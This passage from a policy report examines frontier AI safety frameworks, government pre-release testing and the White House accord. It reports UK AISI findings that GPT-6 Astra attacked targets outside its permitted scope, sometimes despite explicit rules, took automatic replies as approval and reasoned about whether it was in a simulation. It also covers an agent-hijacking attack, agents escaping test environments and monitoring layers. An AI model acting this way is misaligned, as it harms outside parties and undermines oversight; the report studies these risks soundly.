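| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Internal safety councils oversee the framework |
| What the company publishes | New text, log of changes, risk reports, safety goals | New text, test results with major releases | New text, test results with major releases |
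| Role of outsiders | Review some risk reports | Test models or give opinions when OpenAI asks | Governments may hear of serious unmitigated risks |

At all three companies, the people who approve a change work for the company or sit on its board. Outsiders can comment on a revision but cannot block it.

### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic became the first company to publish this kind of framework when it released the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level came with its own protections, and Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more capable than its protections could handle.

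An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a section on restricting deployment and further scaling. Version 2.0, of October 2024, reorganised the policy around capability thresholds but kept the basic rule restricting both. By May 2025, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the company had put the stronger safeguards in place. If the safeguards were late, the company would rely on temporary measures. If those also failed, it would withdraw or delete the model and hold back the training of equally capable ones.

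Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the strictest measures are now recommendations. An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the company's earlier pledge. Anthropic will delay a model if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. However, the policy would not oblige Anthropic to stop if it were slightly behind another company, whatever its own tests had found.

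Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with target dates. Its risk reports explain the dangers its models pose and why the company considers its safeguards adequate. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often left it unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to apply rules that depended on a clear answer. Governments had not acted as quickly as the company had hoped. Some protections planned for the most capable models, especially security against the best-resourced states, were probably more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

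*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts part of this reasoning. Its analysts think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow in practice, and they see value in the roadmap and the risk reports. But they point out that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. They also fear that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

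The argument from honesty is strongest if Anthropic would have broken the pledge, which outsiders cannot know. The company dropped the pledge before any model had publicly forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Under version 3.0, unless a law requires Anthropic to hold a model back, the company must be willing to do so itself.

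In February 2026, Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building its own method of finding *jailbreaks* (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it kept the goal's original wording online, so readers can at least check the result against it.

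Anthropic's policy has continued to change quickly. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026, and the company had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that help develop new biological or chemical weapons. It also lists changes to what the company may redact and to how it reviews the reports. Frequent revision helps keep a policy current, but it makes the reports harder to compare. If two successive reports each place a model below the threshold, the second model may still be more dangerous, because the threshold may have moved.

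Anthropic still uses its safety policy to make decisions. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company activated part of the policy in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

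### When a rival releases a model without the same controls

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to reduce the safeguards it requires for a type of risk if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level for that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

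The case for a clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards under set conditions rests on *marginal risk*, the harm that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Filters and access limits prevent much less harm once people can download an equally capable model without them, but filters still block legitimate questions from students and safety officers. Keeping a filter could even make matters worse if it drives customers to a less careful company. A written clause may also be better than none, since a company under enough pressure might loosen its safeguards secretly.

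Critics say one careless company could lower the standard for everyone. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked OpenAI's change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, but its safeguards could still weaken considerably. If its filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet this condition. If every company had the same clause, all of them could fall almost to the level of the least careful.

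The main constraint is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. Even someone with no stake in the answer would find this hard to judge. Each company that relaxes its safeguards may add only a little risk, but ten companies reasoning this way could together add a lot. A second model without safeguards may also add risk because it is cheaper, easier to use or better at some step of an attack than the first.

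Other companies use similar reasoning in their frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it followed its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's current policy goes further in one respect, because it ties the decision to delay a model to the company's position relative to its competitors. Anthropic could decline to delay simply because a rival was close behind, while OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model.

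These clauses would do less damage if an outside assessor had to confirm that the conditions were met. The assessor could check the rival's safeguards and publish an estimate of the added risk before the company relaxed its own. Neither OpenAI's clause nor the Seoul commitments require outside confirmation.

### How a threshold changed the controls on Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI had to apply its rules for the Critical level. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has defined safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model can reach the Critical level for cyber by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, as Astra did, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected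 target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had not finished its tests, but it began to treat the model as possibly Critical and tightened its controls. It had taken the same approach in 2025 with models that showed advanced skill in biology. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent several more weeks under rules meant for a less capable model.

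OpenAI changed its controls on Astra immediately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption for the model files. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, and a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August.

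Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was hard to interpret, partly because the model might have seen some of the flaws in its training data. Over the following weeks, OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

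OpenAI then limited access by type of work. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber tasks, and customers of Daybreak Blue, a defensive security programme, were to follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the general release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. Because the model's training did not stop about one in twelve of these requests, OpenAI also relies on separate filters and monitoring.

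Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits these limits will also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

The threshold made a difference, since OpenAI tightened its controls well before the release. But OpenAI had to work out for itself what adequate protection at the Critical level would involve. *Path to Astra* explains what the safeguards had to cover and concludes in the same post that they are good enough for release. It is also hard to tell how strictly OpenAI followed the rule on halting development. It paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The rule allows development to resume once the company has specified suitable safeguards, and the company decides when it has done so.

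OpenAI soon applied the Critical rating to more models. On 27 October, less than eight weeks after Astra's release, it released GPT-6.1 Terra to all subscribers on several ChatGPT plans, at half the price of its predecessor for developers. Help Net Security reports that Terra also meets the Critical threshold and keeps the protections built for Astra. Nine days later, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received it at first. Models with the same rating can therefore have very different access rules, so a customer or regulator cannot infer those rules from the rating alone.

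### Telling an update from a weakening

Companies nearly always present a revision as an improvement. Three questions help to check that claim. Did the company announce the change before it had a model that needed the change? Does the company cite new evidence about the danger or the safeguards? Is the new protection at least as strong as the old?

The most important question is whether a revision reduces protection. A company that strengthens a control at the last minute may have planned badly, but it has not reduced protection. If a revision does reduce protection, the company needs evidence that the old control was unnecessary or did not work. Its explanation is more credible if it changed the rule early, when it could not be sure which of its models would benefit. A single revision may also strengthen one rule and weaken another, so it is best to assess each change separately.

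Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, changed one footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, which specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

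Anthropic made the change before the release, but the model must have been nearly finished by then. It described the revision as minor in its note and offered no new evidence. Protection fell because the standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop a skilled employee acting alone. The weakening was narrow, since the requirements for outside attackers stayed the same. Anthropic could reasonably argue that few companies can stop an expert who already has access to their systems, but that was equally true when it wrote the stricter version, and the argument would have been more convincing months earlier.

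OpenAI's revision of 15 April 2025 is more mixed. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk the day before it released its o3 model. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlighted the removal in its headline. In the framework's first version, the highest level of persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and said it would deal with the problem by other means, such as its rules on how people may use its models.

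This reasoning relied on a definition and offered no new evidence that persuasive models were less dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it unconvincing. He agreed that society needs its own defences against manipulation but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The change weakened the framework on this point, because no level of persuasive skill would now oblige the company to hold back a model. Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks.

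The same revision improved other parts of the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading, found that the new version was much better than the old one at addressing models that might act against the company while staff use them internally. It also objected that OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. The new rules on internal use still count as an update because they increased protection.

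The questions measure what a company has promised, which may differ from what it would do. Anthropic weakened its policy by this test when it dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0, because it cited evidence that the pledge was hard to keep, not that the danger had shrunk. The public lost either its clearest assurance that one of the leading developers would stop or, if Anthropic would never have paused, only a promise that it should not have relied on.

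## Government testing before release

Companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one of their thresholds, but the largest developers also let governments examine their models. In *pre-release testing*, a government body or other outsider evaluates a model before the public can use it. The best-known government testers are CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, so both depend on voluntary agreements.

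### How a testing agreement works

CAISI's agreements let government evaluators examine a model before its release and assess it again afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, adds that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If testers of the chatbot with a filter against questions about poison gas met only refusals, they would learn that the filter works on the questions they tried, but not how much the model knows about the gas. With the filter off, they can measure that knowledge and judge how much harm would follow if the filter failed. They can also look for ways past the filter when it is on.

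Testers can evaluate a model without receiving its files. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that UK AISI tested Astra through an *endpoint*, a connection for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers. The endpoint gave testers Astra's full chain of thought, so they could compare the model's reasoning with its actions.

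CAISI mainly tests for abilities that matter to national security, such as those related to cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so evaluators can presumably use questions too sensitive to show to the company. UK AISI has a wider programme, which it says includes tests of whether models would sabotage safety research and how well companies' internal monitors withstand attack.

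The testers then tell the developer what they found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example in unusual detail. It involves ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI received early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a *hijacking* attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, and succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

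OpenAI says the collaboration improved security. But CAISI found these flaws in a product that customers could already use, so early access does not guarantee that testers will find a problem before release.

The developer decides what to do with the results. NIST describes the aim of its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and neither NIST nor the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can order a company to delay a model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits AISI with helping companies fix weaknesses before models reach wide use. Companies have good reason to fix a specific flaw that a tester has demonstrated, because attackers might find it too. A finding about a model's general behaviour is harder to act on. If a model tends to exceed its permissions, the company may need to retrain it, and in the meantime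 must either delay the release or rely on other safeguards.

### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model under particular conditions, so more training, a new filter or a new tool can make it out of date. NIST's announcement provides for assessment after release, so evaluators can repeat a test, but it does not mention any requirement that the developer report changes or resubmit the model. A second test therefore depends on the developer's cooperation and on the institute having time.

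A test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Testers normally limit how much computing a model can use on a task. AISI found that raising this limit changes the model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the best models appear to be improving. A customer who uses more computing than the testers did may get more capability from the same model. Better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task, can have a similar effect.

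Institutes can limit this problem by recording the computing budget and tools used for each result. If prices later fall enough that ordinary users can afford ten times that budget, evaluators will know that the old result probably understates what the model can do. They will still need access to the model to rerun the test.

### What survived a change of government

American testing began under President Biden, who wanted some duties to be compulsory. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (order 14110, October 2023) concerned *dual-use foundation models*, its term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such a threat: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human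 control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

The order instructed the Commerce Department to require developers of such models to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. The initial reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations used in training, and Commerce had to update the technical conditions for reporting as needed. The government would therefore have learned about a dangerous model even if the company did not want to share it for testing.

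The testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI followed in August 2024. By then the American and British institutes had agreed to test models together. AISI lists joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published that November, and of OpenAI's o1, published in December. A month later President Trump revoked order 14110, which removed the basis for the reporting duties.

The administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and described its purpose more narrowly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The institute's core work remained largely the same. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a leading role in assessing what AI means for national security.

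In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST does not explain which terms changed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased.

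The voluntary agreements outlasted the compulsory reporting. The reporting duties rested on the executive order, so the new president could end them by revoking it. The agreements could continue as long as the government body and the company both wanted them to. The new administration wanted to know early what the models could do, and the companies probably preferred voluntary testing to whatever might replace it.

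But the government gave up its means of getting information from an unwilling developer. The public also seems to have lost a source of information, because AISI's list, which runs to late October 2026, contains no later joint pre-release report on an American model. The two institutes still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. They can test an open-weight model without an agreement, but only once it is available.

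CAISI is also exposed to politics. It has no permanent legal standing, and by May 2026 Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was forced out four days into the job. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was giving CAISI access to its unreleased models while in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A developer in that position might reasonably worry about who would see the test results, and a voluntary agreement works only while the developer is willing to share.

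### What order 14409 asks for

By the spring of 2026, the administration wanted earlier access to models with strong cyber skills. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation. Some accounts wrongly say he signed that draft. On 2 June he signed an order that reduced the period to at most 30 days.

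Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce two things, one of which was the classified cyber benchmark. Agencies must "develop and maintain" this benchmark. Before setting the threshold, the NSA director consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

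The second was a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The government and the developer then jointly choose *trusted partners*, which get the model early to strengthen their defences. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get such help.

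In the order's text, as published by the Federal Register, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as the time before public release. If the partners use the model for a month before the public gets it, a government given the full 30 days will have seen it two months ahead of the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also fit the order's framework.

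A month should be long enough to run existing tests but, judging by UK AISI's experience, much too short to design a demanding new one. The institute spent five months building its hardest simulated network. The value of the access period therefore depends heavily on how well agencies maintain their tests between models.

The word "maintain" is the order's only provision for keeping the cyber benchmark current. It implies that agencies should replace tests that have become too easy, but the order sets no review date and names no event that would trigger a review. It also does not require the NSA director to reconsider the threshold after setting it. If the director set the threshold in August 2026 and never changed it, more and more models would pass it, including many that were no longer unusual, and the government would have less time to examine each one.

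The order also leaves out dangers other than cyber attacks. A model that could help design a biological weapon but had modest cyber skills would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order does not name CAISI and gives its parent body, NIST, only a consultative role.

| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
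| Dangers used to define the models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber attacks |
| What developers had to do | Report training plans, security and red-team results | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary |
| Early access for the government | Left to separate agreements | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| How it was to stay current | Commerce updates the technical conditions as needed | Agencies "maintain" the benchmark |
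| Position at the end of 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force |

Order 14409 has no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests. The developer could delay the release, add safeguards or go ahead.

The government has other ways to apply pressure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to two events between June and August, before agencies had finished the framework. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before a wider launch. De Mooy argues that companies probably cooperated because they expected resisting to be worse for them. If so, the process is less voluntary than the order's wording suggests, and companies are less certain about what the government will accept.

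### The confidential framework

Agencies finished the framework on time. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 3 August) reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

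A few details come from unnamed sources. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, describes reviews of closed models in secure environments and an exemption for open-source models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites people who told Politico that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and leave out cheaper ones. These accounts are second-hand, and nobody outside the process can check them against the text.

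If they are right, the exemption for open-source models is a significant gap. Testing before release matters most for these models because a company cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters after release.

The public also has little information about which models the government has reviewed. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. GPT-6 Astra is a confirmed case only because OpenAI chose to mention it. Sam Altman said in early September that the company had submitted the model and found the process "productive". If a company did not submit its model and stayed silent, outsiders could not distinguish it from one that had taken part without saying so.

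The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask it to release the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right also wants it published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Large companies that know what the government looks for can prepare their models and plan their launch dates, while a smaller developer has to guess and may not learn that its model qualifies until late in development.

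There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of the process secret. Semafor's writer argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming, which could help it with both attack and defence. He also thinks there is little to reveal, because the science of testing AI is so young that no agency can certify a model as safe. Secrecy protects the tests too, because if developers could see the questions, their models might learn the answers in training and the scores would no longer mean much.

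These arguments justify hiding the questions and any flaws that testers discover, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls, under which the government has long published the encryption strength or computing performance that brings a product under the rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review and the date it last revised the threshold. An attacker would learn almost nothing from that date, but without it outsiders cannot judge whether agencies are maintaining the benchmark.

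The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify.

### How Washington restricted British testing

UK AISI publishes more of its findings than the American government does, but it mostly tests American models, so its access depends partly on American policy. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays Politico's reporting. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems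 were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

AISI had already lost access to one important model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

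The American request lasted little more than two weeks after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The companies' agreements with AISI did not protect British access when the White House objected, and the White House could make the same request again.

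The American reasoning has some merit, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous whoever has it, and each extra recipient makes theft more likely. But requiring the United States to finish first could leave British testers no time before release. If American agencies took their full 30 days and the company launched soon afterwards, British testers would be examining a model that customers already had.

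### What repeated tests found about Astra

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show the value of giving successive models the same test. The institute tested whether a model would attack outsiders to complete a cyber exercise. It built the test after models had done this in real incidents, including one during AISI's own testing. The test concerned *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that the target uses.

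Souly and colleagues used a model to write 100 scenarios. In each one, the model under test faces a difficult cyber challenge with a stated list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The test was entirely simulated, with other AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5, playing the computer systems and people such as volunteer software maintainers. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model itself would do.

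According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on an outside target in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested that model on fewer scenarios. The rate more than quadrupled between Sol and Astra, which were released less than two months apart. If AISI had tested only Astra, it could not have known whether the behaviour was becoming more or less common.

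The researchers also tested how much clearer instructions would help. They took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra outside its permitted targets in early testing and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it. Much of the problem therefore came from ambiguous instructions, which developers can easily fix, but in those four runs Astra went outside its permitted targets despite an explicit rule.

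In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while neither of the older models ever asked for permission. Nobody was there to answer, so it received a standard automatic message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. It treated this message as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Many test systems use such messages. A company that leaves agents to work unattended could keep the automatic reply from being taken as approval by making it refuse any request to go beyond the stated targets.

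These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, OpenAI also found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both sets of results could be correct, because OpenAI's simulation covered a lot of everyday work, while AISI designed its scenarios to tempt a model that had run out of legitimate options. A model can behave better most of the time but worse in rare situations, where its misbehaviour may do more damage.

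The rise from 0% to 29.2% may partly reflect greater skill, not just greater willingness to attack. A model must be both willing to try an attack and able to complete it, and some runs ended because the model got stuck at an early step, such as creating a false identity. Either cause is a concern for someone trying to prevent harm, but the distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to retrain the model or restrict what it can access.

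AISI regards *simulation awareness* as the main limit on its results. Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its surroundings were real, and it may have acted more freely when it suspected they were not. The researchers think this explains some of Astra's behaviour but still find the behaviour concerning. They conclude that companies increasingly need protections outside the model, such as isolated test environments and monitoring. OpenAI's normal filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour they saw.

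The institute published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. AISI had tested the model before release, so OpenAI may have known about the behaviour earlier. But customers had no independent account of it when they first got access.

AISI's next major result, reported on 1 December, showed an even larger difference between model generations. The test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

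| Model | Completed attacks on outside targets (September) | Zero Energy successes (December) | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both versions of Astra solved Zero Energy every time, so it was saturated as soon as AISI announced it. AISI could still tell the two models apart because it had recorded time and cost, and the newer model needed less than half as much of each. More people can afford and repeat a cheaper attack, so a regulator that looked only at the success rate would have missed an important change.

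The results come with many qualifications. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small, had no real users and did not depend on cloud services. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers as saying that the models in effect started inside a network that had already been breached. They had no passwords but did not have to get past the outer defences. However, AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human guide.

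Based on the findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations well beyond the AI industry to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline. It also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The new version should better measure what an attacker could do, but its results will not be directly comparable with December's. To measure progress across the change, AISI will need to retest at least one of the older models, so OpenAI will have to keep that model available with its safeguards off.

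## The White House accord and its deadlines

Government testers can report their findings to a company, but the company decides whether to change anything. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns that decision. The six companies that signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026 promised to monitor their own models, check that the monitoring works, and have an outsider check it too. Crowell & Moring saw this as a change of direction. In June Trump had ordered agencies to set up government review of new models, but in September he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing".

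### The four layers

The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. The accord's first layer is internal controls. During training and deployment, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and their *alignment*, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend. Examples of areas to monitor in the accord are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording with disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

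The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies promise to "empower" this team, which matters because staff who raise concerns can be overruled. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

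For the third layer, each company will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and either one is enough to keep the promise. An auditor usually compares what a company does with a written standard, while an evaluator usually tests the model or its safeguards directly. For the chatbot with a filter against questions about poison gas, an auditor might confirm that staff had reviewed every flagged request, and an evaluator would try to get past the filter.

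The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Directors can overrule executives, so this layer has the most authority. It depends heavily on the other layers, because few directors could test a model themselves.

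The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but a control can work as intended and still be out of date. If the company gave the chatbot access to the web, an auditor could still truthfully report that the filter for typed questions works as intended, even though it doesn't cover text from web pages. To catch this gap, the auditor would have to judge whether the original design still suits the model, which none of the quoted clauses requires.

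Monitoring under the first layer should at least reveal that the model has become more capable. But the quoted clauses contain no capability thresholds and describe no situation in which a company must hold a model back.

### What the text leaves out

The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accept that it may make sense over time to turn the four steps into law, and they say they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

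The quoted text has no other procedure for keeping the accord current. It sets no date for reviewing the four layers, and "regularly" could mean every month or every two years. It also has no procedure for amendments, so it is unclear whether all six companies and the president would have to approve a change. By December, SpaceX had taken xAI's place among the companies, but no quoted clause covers how a new company takes on the promises of the company it replaces.

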